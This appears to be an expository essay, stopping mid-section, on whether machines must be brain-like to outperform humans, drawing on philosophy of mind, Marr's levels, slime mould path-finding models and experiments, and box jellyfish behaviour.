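# Whether machines must work like the human brain to outperform it: the evidence from animals and from organisms without brains

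## What the argument claims

Engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) build machines to do things people do with their minds, such as playing chess or recognising a face. Few of these machines work much like a human brain. Some people conclude from this that machines will never surpass humans. Others think it makes no difference, and point to animals and simpler organisms that manage well with small brains or none. The dispute is about whether the way a system works limits what it can do, and it draws on biology, the philosophy of mind and computing.

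### The objection and the reply

The objection holds that the human brain has some feature that machines lack, and that nothing without it can surpass people. Neuroscientists have proposed many such features. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neurobiologist Mac Shine stresses that neurons are living cells and that no two look alike. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, points to neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread across brain regions and let an animal adapt to a new situation within seconds or minutes. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, have nothing quite like either. Ramaswamy holds that they have "no way to reason" as a brain does.

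Those are claims about what machines lack, but the objection also requires a claim about what machines need. That is harder to find, and the same article reports that artificial networks already beat world champions at chess and Go. Subhash Kak did make such a claim in *Artificial and Biological Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-2000s. Kak argued that machines cannot use inner representations, meaning internal states that stand for things in the world and that a system uses to guide what it does. Kak concluded that machines could never match even animals, and gave as an example the pigeon's ability to pick out photographs with trees in them, a kind of task that image-recognition programs now do routinely.

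The usual reply is that the feature machines lack may not matter. A short version appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, under the heading *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* Brains consist of parts that people can study, so people may be able to build the feature into machines. If they can't, machines could do the same kind of work in another way, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves very differently from Garry Kasparov. On this view, the important question is whether machines become able to predict and steer the world.

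Set out in steps, the second half of that reply looks like this:

1. Some systems do a task better than people while working differently from a human brain.
2. If a system does that, then working as a human brain does is not necessary for outdoing people at that task.
3. So, for some tasks at least, working as a human brain does is not necessary for outdoing people.
4. What holds for those tasks one at a time also holds for most cognitive tasks taken together.
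5. So a system could match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks without working as a human brain does.

The argument draws two conclusions about systems that don't work as a human brain does, and the two are easy to confuse. The *task claim* is that such a system can outperform humans at a given task. The *generality claim* is that such a system can match or exceed humans across most cognitive tasks. One clear case establishes the task claim for that task, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. The generality claim depends on step 4, which nothing in steps 1 to 3 supports. Deep Blue, for example, played only chess. Perhaps each narrow task has its own shortcut, while general intelligence (the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones) requires something that no collection of shortcuts provides.

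The supplement's example, Deep Blue, supports the claim about specific tasks, but its conclusion is about predicting and steering the world, which is about as general as an ability can be. So the conclusion, though it may be true, needs support from something other than chess.

Organisms without brains are rather poor examples for step 1. A slime mould can find a short path between two pieces of food, but it does not do so better than a person with a map. It shows only that a system without neurons can do the task. This is a weaker claim than step 1, but still useful, because many people would have guessed that the task required a brain.

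### Turing's remark and Putnam's octopus

The idea that a machine might think differently from a human is as old as the modern debate. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator, communicating only in writing, tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing considered the objection that the game is unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass as a person, even while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does".

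Turing called this a very strong objection, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game would therefore settle little, though passing it would count for something. His reply allows for thinking unlike a human's, but gives no example of it or argument that it exists. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing is more definite that the use of electricity by both brains and modern computers is only a superficial similarity. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, and Turing held that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He suggested looking for mathematical analogies of function to find real similarities.

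Philosophers turned this into the thesis of multiple realisability, which holds that different physical mechanisms can produce the same function or mental state. Hilary Putnam (1975) gave its best-known defence in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. Putnam was arguing against the theory that every mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If pain is such a state, then everything that feels pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, must be capable of that same state. Because the theory covers every mental state, a single exception would refute it. Putnam proposed hunger as the exception, because both an octopus and a mammal can be hungry and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that their underlying physical states differ.

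The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces fifty years of replies to Putnam, not all of which bear on machines. David Lewis, and later Jaegwon Kim, answered that each mental state might be identical to a physical state within one kind of creature, so that pain in humans is one physical state and pain in molluscs another. That saves a modest version of the theory Putnam attacked, but it doesn't weaken the argument about machines, since it grants that different matter can do the same job. The argument would be weaker if the variety among creatures turned out to be smaller than it looks. Putnam himself noted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have virtually identical structures. Perhaps nervous systems converge too. The philosopher John Bickle has stressed that neuroscientists, in their working methods,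 assume that neural mechanisms carry over from species to species. In any case, the octopus has neurons, so it is at most an example of variety among nervous systems.

Putnam's argument has a further limit, which matters more for AI. It implies that a mind does not need any particular material, but not obviously that a mind can do without a particular organisation. Putnam thought that similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. By that reasoning, a machine that behaved like a person in all kinds of situations would probably have internal states related to one another much as a person's are, whatever it was made of. Putnam later went further and argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, but that is a separate thesis and needs its own defence.

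### Marr's three levels

The standard terms for the ways a machine can differ from a brain come from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr, who studied how brains and computers see, held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, how it represents the information and what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry this out. Marr illustrated the levels with a supermarket cash register, but adding 27 and 15 in three other ways makes the same point.

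| | What it computes | Representation and procedure | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | The sum, 42 | One rod of beads for each power of ten. The user adds 1 on the tens rod; the units rod has no room for 5 more, so the user takes 5 away there and adds another ten. | Wood, plus the user's hands and brain |
| Chip | The sum, 42 | Binary digits, 11011 and 01111. The circuit adds column by column and carries whenever a column reaches two, which gives 101010. | Transistors |
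| In the head | The sum, 42 | Decimal digits. 7 and 5 make 12; keep the 2 and carry the 1; then 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4. | Neurons |

The first column is the same all the way down. Rules such as "the order of the numbers makes no difference" hold for addition however anyone performs it. The other columns vary, and they vary somewhat independently. A child and a cash register, Marr observed, may follow the same carrying procedure in entirely different materials. (The abacus is a slightly awkward case, because it adds nothing unless somebody moves the beads. Part of the competence belongs to the user.)

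Marr used the levels to answer an objection related to the one about missing features. The objection is that brains work in parallel, doing many things at once, whereas computers work serially, one step after another. Marr answered that this is a difference of procedure, and that a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. So the difference is no reason to deny that a computer could do the same tasks.

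The argument seems right about what is possible. But Marr also said that the levels are only *loosely* independent. Thirty-seven can be written as XXXVII, for example, but multiplying in Roman numerals is hard. Brains have about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while the computers of Marr's day had roughly as many connections as logic gates, so procedures that are efficient in a brain could be inefficient in a machine. A function that is possible in principle in a different material may therefore be impractical.

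The levels also help clarify the complaint that AI "isn't how the mind works". Researchers who model human thought distinguish functional models, which reproduce what the mind does, from structural ones, which also reproduce how it does it. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) places most current AI, including large language models, on the functional side, as impressive at specific tasks but a poor explanation of the mind. That is a fair criticism of a program offered as a theory of human thinking, but it has no bearing on how well the program plays chess.

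### Brain-like in what respect?

"Works like a brain" is too vague to be true or false. A system can be brain-like, that is, resemble the human brain, in at least four respects:

- its parts, such as units that fire in brief spikes, or layers of units wired somewhat like those of the visual cortex
- its learning process, for instance learning by exploring its surroundings, or taking up easy things before hard ones
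- its internal representations, where researchers compare activity inside the system with recordings from brains
- its pattern of errors, meaning that it hesitates and goes wrong where people do

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), a proposal for measuring such resemblances, makes finer distinctions. It separates built-in assumptions and general principles of computation, such as saving energy, from structure and training. It also treats similar behaviour, similar representations and biological realism as distinct goals, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. The networks that recognise objects in photographs are somewhat brain-like in structure, because their layered design came from work on the visual cortex of cats. They are much less brain-like in how they learn, because they use backpropagation, a method of working out which connections to adjust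 that did not come directly from neuroscience. They therefore only partly answer Kak, since the machine that learned to find the trees had some help from the brain's design.

The pattern of errors is on the list because it is evidence about procedure. Someone who adds 27 and 15 and gets 32 has probably forgotten to carry. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend using the systematic mistakes of AI systems in the same way, to infer what goes on inside them. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that giving the same right answers as people is not enough to make a machine human-like, and that it should also show similar uncertainty and make similar errors. A machine that outperforms people makes fewer mistakes than they do, but it may still do worse on the questions people find hard.

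### Three meanings of "without a brain"

The organisms that people bring into this argument lack a brain in different senses, and each sense bears on a different supposed requirement.

Slime moulds and plants have no neurons at all. If one of them does something well, then neurons are not necessary for doing it.

Jellyfish have neurons but no single organ that integrates their signals, so the phrase *without a central brain* applies to animals like them. Many of their neurons form a nerve net, which is a mesh of scattered cells rather than a compact cluster, or ganglion. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, warn against picturing the mesh as random or primitive. Even the small polyp *Hydra*, a relative of the jellyfish, has at least eleven types of neuron in its net, and nerve nets in this group of animals can be partly centralised, with sensory cells clustered around the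 mouth. The lack of a centre is therefore a matter of degree. Because jellyfish have neurons, they provide no evidence about what organisms can do without them.

*Liquid brains, solid brains* (2019) classes ant colonies as "liquid" networks, whose members move about and keep no lasting connections, unlike the fixed wiring of a "solid" brain. Although a colony has no brain of its own, each ant has one. The colony's successes therefore show that a group can solve a problem with nobody in charge, but not that it can do so without brains.

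The study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms with simple nervous systems or none is called basal cognition. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, explains that its supporters start from the premise that complex cognition must have evolved from something simpler. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* sets out the sceptics' objection that what is called "learning" or "memory" in an organism without neurons may be nothing like what psychologists mean by those words. This dispute hardly matters for the task claim, because a path is just as short whatever we call the process that found it. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to treat the slime mould as the first stage in a progression towards general intelligence, because there may be no such progression if its "memory" is a different sort of thing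 from human memory.

### What an analogy can contribute

Suppose an organism or a machine performs some task without being brain-like in some stated respect. One might hope to get three things from the case.

An actual case can serve as an existence proof, showing that something is possible. The usual example is an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. A case can also suggest a mechanism that an engineer might borrow, as the designers of image-recognition networks borrowed layers from the visual cortex. Finally, it can be evidence of how easily evolution or engineers could produce such a thing again, or produce something more ambitious.

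An existence proof does not show how hard a solution is to find. If one organism solves a problem without a brain, the problem has a brainless solution, but that single case does not show how many lineages never found it. Similarly, a winning lottery ticket proves that someone can win, but one cannot work out the odds without knowing how many tickets lost. Repeated cases are better evidence. Octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes of almost the same structure, which suggests that such an eye does not require extraordinary luck. Even this is evidence about evolution, though, and engineers work under different constraints.

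Possibility in theory also doesn't guarantee much in practice. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, compares brains with insect swarms and finds that their different makeup need not imply different cognitive abilities in theory, but that in practice brains process information far faster and scale up far better.

Likewise, the fact that nobody has found a brainless organism with anything like human general intelligence does not show that there could not be one. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) chart known organisms, machines and hybrids of the two by how complex they are in several respects, and find large empty regions. In their chart of systems without nervous systems, they interpret the gaps mostly as places that evolution and engineers have not yet reached. They argue that evolution has explored only a narrow range of designs, constrained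 by pressure to save energy and by the parts already available. But they also allow that physical constraints keep some regions empty, and a gap in the chart does not by itself show whether a design is impossible or untried.

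## How a slime mould finds short paths without neurons

The slime mould in these arguments is nearly always *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow organism that creeps over rotting wood and eats bacteria, yeasts and fungal spores. At the life stage researchers study, it is a single giant cell with millions of nuclei drifting in a shared fluid. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, it can cover 900 square centimetres, about one and a half sheets of A4 paper, and crawl at up to 5 centimetres an hour. If someone cuts it up, each piece behaves as a separate organism within minutes, and pieces that meet again can fuse. Researchers can therefore spread it into almost any shape, which makes it unusually convenient for experiments.

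The leading edge of the cell is a dense fan. Behind it, the body thins out into a network of tubes. The tubes have walls of stiff gel and contain a runnier fluid called the sol. The walls contract rhythmically, about once every two minutes according to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*. The contractions push the sol back and forth through the network, and the sol carries nutrients, chemical signals and the cell's own material.

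### From contraction to thicker tubes

Each patch of the cell contracts and relaxes at its own rate, using the same proteins that make human muscles contract. When the surface of a patch detects food or moisture, the patch contracts more often and becomes softer. Fluid moves easily into a soft region, so the body flows towards the food. Bright light and certain salts make a patch contract less often and stiffen, which keeps fluid out. Neighbouring patches pull on one another until their rhythms match, so a change at one end of the cell spreads to the other as a wave of contraction.

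Tubes that lie along the wave's direction receive a lot of fluid and thicken, while those that lie across it receive little and waste away. A thicker tube lets more fluid through, which thickens it further. Each stretch of tube only has to respond to the flow inside it, so no part of the cell has to compare routes or measure their lengths.

A chemical may also be involved. Biologists have found signs of a substance, perhaps calcium or the energy-carrying molecule ATP, that softens the cell, travels with the fluid and strengthens the contractions that move the fluid. *Thoughts from the forest floor* suggests that the cell probably uses both mechanisms. The softening substance cannot explain everything, because repellents make the cell stiffer.

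### The flow model

Atsushi Tero, Ryo Kobayashi and Toshiyuki Nakagaki turned this feedback into a mathematical model in 2007, and most later work starts from it. It treats the slime mould as a network of pipes and has two equations. The first gives the flow through one tube:

Q = D(p₁ − p₂)/L

Here Q is the flow, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the two ends, L is the length of the tube and D is its conductivity, which measures how easily fluid gets through. Doubling the radius of a tube multiplies D by sixteen. The equation has the same form as Ohm's law for electric circuits, with pressure in place of voltage and L/D in place of resistance. As much fluid flows out of each junction as flows in, except at the two food sources, where the model feeds in one unit of flow at one and removes one unit at the other.

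The second equation gives the rate at which a tube's conductivity changes:

dD/dt = |Q| − D

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the flow counts, not its direction. Flow builds a tube up, while the tube decays in proportion to its conductivity. A tube with no flow therefore shrinks until it disappears, and a tube stays the same only if the size of its flow equals its conductivity.

Suppose two tubes of lengths 1 and 2 connect the food sources, and both start with a conductivity of 1. The pressure difference across them is the same, so the flow divides in proportion to D/L, which is 1 for the short tube and 1/2 for the long one. So the short tube carries 2/3 of the fluid and the long tube 1/3. Both flows are below 1, so both tubes shrink, but the long one shrinks twice as fast.

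One can follow the process by hand by moving time forward one whole unit at each step. A tube's new conductivity is then D + (|Q| − D), which equals |Q|, the amount of flow it carried in the previous step.

| Step | D, short tube | D, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
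| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The short tube's advantage in conductivity doubles at each step, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1, because the long tube is twice as long. The short tube itself shrinks at first, since one unit of flow cannot maintain two tubes of conductivity 1, and then it recovers as it takes over the other tube's share. (With smaller time steps the changes are slower and smoother, but the winner is the same.)

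The two tubes cannot share the flow permanently. By the first equation, a tube's flow equals its conductivity only when the pressure difference equals its length. Both tubes have the same pressure difference but different lengths, so at most one can meet this condition. Once the pressure difference has settled at 1, the short tube holds steady and the long one carries only half the flow it needs to keep from shrinking.

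How the flow divides depends only on the ratio of the tubes' lengths, so making both tubes three times as long would not change it. The real organism seems to behave similarly. When researchers gave it a short and a long way round circular arenas of different sizes, it consistently took the short way.

### What mathematicians have proved

Two tubes are an easy case, but a maze may have many junctions and loops. In *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2012) proved that on any network, the model's flow ends up on the shortest routes between the two food sources, as long as every tube starts with some conductivity. If there is a single shortest route, its tubes approach a conductivity of 1 and all the others approach 0. Earlier mathematicians had argued this only for networks that can be drawn flat without crossings, with both food sources on the edge of the same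 region.

The proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing. The main part of this quantity is the total amount of tubing (length times conductivity, added up over all the tubes), divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. In the example above, this part starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.33, 1.2 and 1.11 on its way to 1, the length of the short tube. Bonifaci and colleagues say they found the full formula by analysing parallel tubes, running computer simulations and guessing.

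The theorem has two limits that matter for the real organism. A tube that starts with zero conductivity carries no flow and never grows, so the model can find the shortest path only among routes the slime mould already occupies. The theorem also sets no limit on how long this takes. For two parallel tubes, the conductivity of the longer one eventually decays at a rate of 1 − L₁/L₂, where L₁ is the shorter length. This rate is 1/2 for lengths 1 and 2 but only 1/11 for lengths 10 and 11, so the longer tube can take a long time to disappear when the lengths are nearly equal.

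Real cells are also less regular than the equations assume. In *Convergence of the Non-Uniform Physarum Dynamics*, Karrenbauer, Kolev and Mehlhorn (2020) extended the proof to networks in which some tubes react faster than others, and concluded that the process is fairly robust against noise. They had in mind an experiment in which Nakagaki's team lit two thirds of a plate brightly and kept the rest dark. The slime mould, which avoids light, connected its food with a bent tube that was longer than a straight one but had less of its length in the light.

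The model also simplifies by making the fluid flow steadily, whereas a real plasmodium pulses. In *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes*, Gyllingberg, Tian and Sumpter (2025) let the food sources alternate between feeding material in and drawing it out. Their model still built efficient connections, provided the sources were sufficiently out of step with one another. In *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, Proverbio and Giordano (2025) focused instead on how gel suddenly breaks down into sol once the pressure is high enough. They proved that such thresholds are also enough to produce optimal paths, but warn that the numbers in their model do not correspond exactly to measurable biological quantities.

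Finding short paths therefore doesn't seem to depend on the details of any one model. So when a model produces the same network as the slime mould, this is only weak evidence that the slime mould works as the model does.

### A maze and a railway map

*Physarum* became famous through an experiment that Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth described in a one-page report in Nature, *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000). They covered the floor of a small maze with pieces of the slime mould, which fused into a single cell in the shape of the maze, and put food at two points connected by four routes. As the same researchers described in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), the parts in the dead ends shrank first, and then only the shortest of the remaining tubes was left. The process took a few hours. The team concluded that cellular materials can show "a primitive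 intelligence", but NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that experts on slime moulds considered the result "far from remarkable".

In the usual maze test, a rat starts at the entrance and has to discover the corridors one at a time. This slime mould was in every corridor from the start, so it only had to withdraw from the longer routes, without searching for the shortest one or remembering where it had been. The flow model describes this situation.

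In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues posed a harder problem with no single right answer. They marked out the Tokyo region on a plate, with 36 food sources in the positions of cities, and placed a small plasmodium on Tokyo. Within about 26 hours, the cell had spread over most of the land and then thinned into a network of tubes connecting the cities. In some trials, the researchers shone light on the areas that stood for mountains, lakes and sea to discourage growth there.

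The researchers compared the results with the real railway on three measures. They expressed the first two as multiples of the values for the shortest network that could connect all the cities.

| | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the network | about 1.8 | 1.75 on average, over 21 trials |
| Average distance between cities along the network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14% with the light, 20% without |

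The slime mould roughly matched the railway on length and travel distance but did clearly worse when a link broke. This is impressive for a single cell, but it did not outperform the engineers. It also had an easier task, because the researchers had already decided where the cities were and what a good network should achieve, and it didn't have to buy land or run trains. These differences weaken the comparison made by an artist quoted in Dębińska (2026), *Model organism as boundary object*, who was amazed that a slime mould had solved in a day what presumably took human engineers years. Dębińska argues that experiments of this kind partly produce the resemblance they report, because they start with an empty plate and reduce both systems to lines and points before comparing them.

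The computer model in the same paper supports the task claim better. Tero and colleagues changed the growth rule so that the benefit of extra flow levels off, and had the program push fluid between a different random pair of cities at each step. With suitable settings, the program designed a network that scored 0.7 on resistance to a broken link per unit of length, compared with about 0.5 for both the railway and the slime mould, while travel distances stayed almost the same. The program works nothing like a human brain, yet it outdid a network built by humans on that measure. The measure is narrow because it considers only one broken link at a time, and the researchers point out that the railway's extra track may help when several links fail together.

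### Choosing between two arms

In the maze and map experiments, the slime mould had to connect food it had already found. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, tested whether it could also judge where to look for more. They adapted the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide how long to keep trying both before sticking with the one that seems better.

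In the slime mould's version, the machines were two strips of jelly leading away from a starting block in opposite directions. Each 31-millimetre strip consisted of one-millimetre blocks, some with oats and some blank. One strip might have four oat blocks and the other eight. The first block on each side always contained food, so that the cell would start exploring both. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the researchers counted the strip that the cell finished first as its choice.

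When the strips were equally good, the cell explored both equally. When one was better, the cell usually advanced along both for about seven blocks and then chose the better one. If the oats lay at random positions, it explored for longer, around eleven blocks. The poorer strip often had more food near the start, but the cell still tended to end up on the richer one, so it was not simply following its first success. In every version with unequal strips, the cell chose the better strip more often than chance would explain, including when both strips had the same number of food blocks but one had twice as much oat in total.

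The researchers then asked what rule could produce this behaviour. They wrote down ten candidates and calculated which one best predicted the cells' movements. The simplest was to keep going in the same direction as before. The most elaborate was the Gittins index, a calculation that takes account of future rewards and is provably optimal for the standard form of the problem. The winner was a rule of middling complexity:

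chance of moving right = A(right) / (A(left) + A(right))

In one simple rule for choosing between two sides, the probability of moving to a side is the number of food blocks found there plus one, divided by the total found on both sides plus two. A cell that has found three on the right and one on the left would move right with a probability of 4/6, or about 67%. In simulations this rule did nearly as well as the optimal one. A cell could follow it without any central calculation, just by growing more readily wherever it has recently fed.

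A rule that looked only at whether the next block contained food did poorly, which is evidence that the cell's past experience affected its choice. The contest does not prove that the slime mould follows the winning rule, though, because an eleventh candidate might have fitted better. Nor did the experiment show any learning from one test to the next. Reid and colleagues tested each cell only once and attributed its skill to evolution. (Whether *Physarum* can learn in a simpler sense, by getting used to a harmless irritant, is a separate matter.)

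People often do badly at bandit problems because they keep switching between the machines. This doesn't show that the slime mould is better at them. People play under different conditions, and they may switch because they suspect that the payouts will change, which is a reasonable suspicion in a casino.

In other experiments, the slime mould makes both sensible and odd choices. It prefers poor food in the dark to better food under bright light, unless the better food is at least five times as concentrated. Yet when it is indifferent between two options, adding a third that is worse than both can make it favour one of the original two. Humans make the same irrational choice, and researchers had looked for the explanation in the brain's reward systems, but the slime mould does it without a brain.

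### Where the slime mould does badly

In some mazes the slime mould does not have to work out the route, because chemicals diffusing from the food mark it. Andrew Adamatzky, a computer scientist, put food at the centre of a circular maze and the slime mould outside. The walls cut into the jelly, so the chemicals could spread only along the corridors. They formed a trail that grew stronger along the route to the food, and the slime mould followed it. *Thoughts from the forest floor* calls its success unsurprising.

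The method works less well in harder mazes. Reid and Beekman (2013), in *Solving the Towers of Hanoi*, used a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves discs between three rods, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each junction of the maze stands for an arrangement of the discs and each corridor for a legal move, so the shortest path is also the quickest solution to the puzzle. The maze has over 32,000 possible paths, compared with four in Nakagaki's. The slime mould sometimes found a shortest path, and Ma, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks*, show one case in which only a shortest path remained after 12 hours. But most of the first networks were longer than necessary.

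This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to the model and guarantees a result only eventually. With so many routes, some may be so close in length that the difference takes a long time to have an effect. The real growth rule may also differ from the model's. Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, note that if doubling the flow less than doubles a tube's growth, several routes can survive permanently. A spare route can be useful to an animal or a railway, so a network that fails to solve the puzzle may still be good for survival.

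Reid and Beekman then cut the main path through the maze and opened a new one elsewhere. This time every slime mould built a network with a path of minimal length, and many of them did so after withdrawing from the maze completely and flowing back in. They may have been avoiding the slime left on their first attempt rather than learning from failure. Ant colonies in the same maze settled more accurately on the shortest path the first time but had more trouble adapting when the maze changed.

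The slime trail that *Physarum* leaves as it moves also helps it escape from a U-shaped trap between it and its food. The cell generally avoids places where it finds slime, so the trail works as a memory outside its body. If experimenters coat the whole surface with slime beforehand, the cell can't recognise its own trail and navigates much less efficiently.

Later experiments found that the slime trail helped in open spaces with obstacles and in a simple labyrinth with two decision points, but not in one with three decision points and several long dead ends. To leave a dead end, a cell had to go back the way it came, and its own slime discouraged it from doing so. Avoiding its slime is a good rule in most situations the slime mould meets on the forest floor, but it apparently cannot suspend the rule when it causes trouble, whereas a person who noticed the problem could decide to ignore marks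 they had left on a wall.

### Droplets, waves and circuits

A maze-solver doesn't need neurons, as the slime mould shows, and it doesn't need to be alive either. Solé and Pla-Mauri list several non-living systems that find efficient paths, including droplets that move towards a chemical source and water that seeps through soil along the line of least resistance. Chemical waves can also find such paths, a possibility that Nakagaki and Yamada also raised in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*. A wave that spreads at the same speed down every corridor of a maze reaches the end first by the shortest route, but someone still has to trace that route back.

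Electric circuits come closest to the slime mould, because the flow model is effectively a circuit. If you replace the corridors of a maze with resistors and connect a battery to the entrance and exit, no current flows into the dead ends, because they lead nowhere. Long detours carry less current than short ones. An ordinary resistor doesn't change with use, so some current keeps flowing along every open route. To pick out one path, engineers can use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Proverbio and Giordano report that circuits inspired by this idea have solved mazes consistently, in simulations and in hardware.

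Current in these systems divides in the way that wastes the least energy. None of the systems calculates a path as a person would with a map and a ruler. In the two-tube example, the waste is the sum of (L/D)Q² over the tubes. At the start, the actual split of 2/3 and 1/3 gives 0.67, while an equal split would give 0.75 and sending everything through the short tube would give 1.

Solé and Pla-Mauri argue that the same principle explains the slime mould. They add the cost of maintaining the tubes to the energy that friction wastes, and show that the network with the lowest total cost is the one that the organism ends up with. They work this out for a ring-shaped experiment in which one arm was 42 millimetres long and the other 13. The lowest cost of running either arm alone is proportional to its length, and sharing the flow between them is never cheaper, so only the short arm survives. (Their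 principle covers how the fluid divides at any moment. For the slower growth of the tubes they need an additional assumption, that the network always changes in the direction that reduces its total cost.)

They also describe a case in which the slime mould looks far cleverer than it is. A cell grows out from a central piece of food in two directions, its branches meet on the far side to form a loop, and then the whole network withdraws. It withdraws because nothing drives fluid through a closed loop with only one food source. Without flow, the second equation of the model reduces to dD/dt = −D, and every tube decays. An observer who didn't know this might think that the cell had surveyed its surroundings, found nothing and given up.

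### What a solved maze is evidence of

All this supports the task claim, but only part of the evidence comes from the slime mould itself. Its failures in the Towers of Hanoi maze don't weaken this evidence, because a single success shows that a task doesn't require neurons. The evidence of outperforming people comes from the tuned program in the Tokyo study.

The same evidence shows that maze-solving is a poor sign of intelligence. If we call the slime mould intelligent because it finds the shortest path, we must also call a droplet or a circuit board that does the same intelligent. Most people would instead conclude that the result alone proves little. Solé and Pla-Mauri go further and deny that the slime mould's success in such experiments reflects any cognitive faculty of its own.

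One objection to that last step is that brain cells obey the same physical laws as droplets, so if a physical explanation were enough to rule out cognition, humans would have none either. This seems right, and it means the answer has to depend on what else the system can do. The slime mould has a better claim to cognition than the droplet. In the bandit experiment, its choices depended on food it had found at different times, and a rule that responded only to food in the next block could not account for them. This is still far from general intelligence, but the maze result does not reveal this difference between the slime mould and the droplet.

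How a system is tested in a maze also affects what its success shows. Psychologists mostly put animals in mazes to study learning, and they look for improvement when an animal tries the same maze again. In the classic slime mould experiments, nobody gave the organism the same maze twice. A rat that has learned a maze, a cell that has shrunk onto one path and a droplet that has drifted to a chemical source may all finish in the same place, but only the rat's performance is evidence of learning.

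Success in these experiments is also weak evidence about other tasks because people did part of the work. In each experiment, they turned a problem into an arrangement of food, light and walls, to which the slime mould's body already responds, and then interpreted the shape it made. Some of the competence therefore belonged to them, as it does to a person using an abacus. This method works very well for finding short paths because a network of tubes can physically form a path. It is much harder to see how people could arrange food, light and walls so that a slime mould could translate a letter or find the flaw in a contract.

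## Learning without a central brain

Researchers test simple organisms for two basic kinds of learning. In habituation, an organism responds less and less to a repeated harmless stimulus, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In associative learning, experiencing two events together, or an action and its result, causes a lasting change in behaviour. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food.

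Simpler processes can look like either kind of learning. A tired muscle also responds less and less. An animal that has just had an electric shock may flinch at anything, including a light that came on with the shock. Most disputes about learning in simple organisms are over whether an experiment has ruled out explanations like these.

### The box jellyfish

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about a centimetre across and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots, which can damage its soft body. Like other jellyfish, it has neurons but no central brain. Instead it has four clusters called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. According to *Setting the Pace*, a ring nerve and a diffuse nerve net carry signals around the body. (News reports often give the animal a thousand neurons in all, but that is the figure for one rhopalium.)

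The box jellyfish swims by contracting its bell to squirt out a jet of water. A thin sheet of muscle around the opening, the velarium, can shift the opening to one side, so the jet leaves at an angle and the animal turns. Petie, Garm and Nilsson (2013), in *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, held jellyfish still in a small tank with a light panel on each of its four walls. When one panel went dark, the opening shifted towards it, which would push a free-swimming animal away from the dark panel. When all four went dark together, the opening stayed centred in more than half of the contractions and shifted in no consistent direction in the rest.

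Jellyfish that had lost one rhopalium still steered correctly. Each rhopalium sees three of the four walls, so the others could probably see what the missing one would have seen. Jellyfish with only one rhopalium left could not steer by the panels. When their opening shifted, it moved in roughly the same direction whichever panel was dark. Steering therefore depends on several rhopalia together, but no particular one has to control it.

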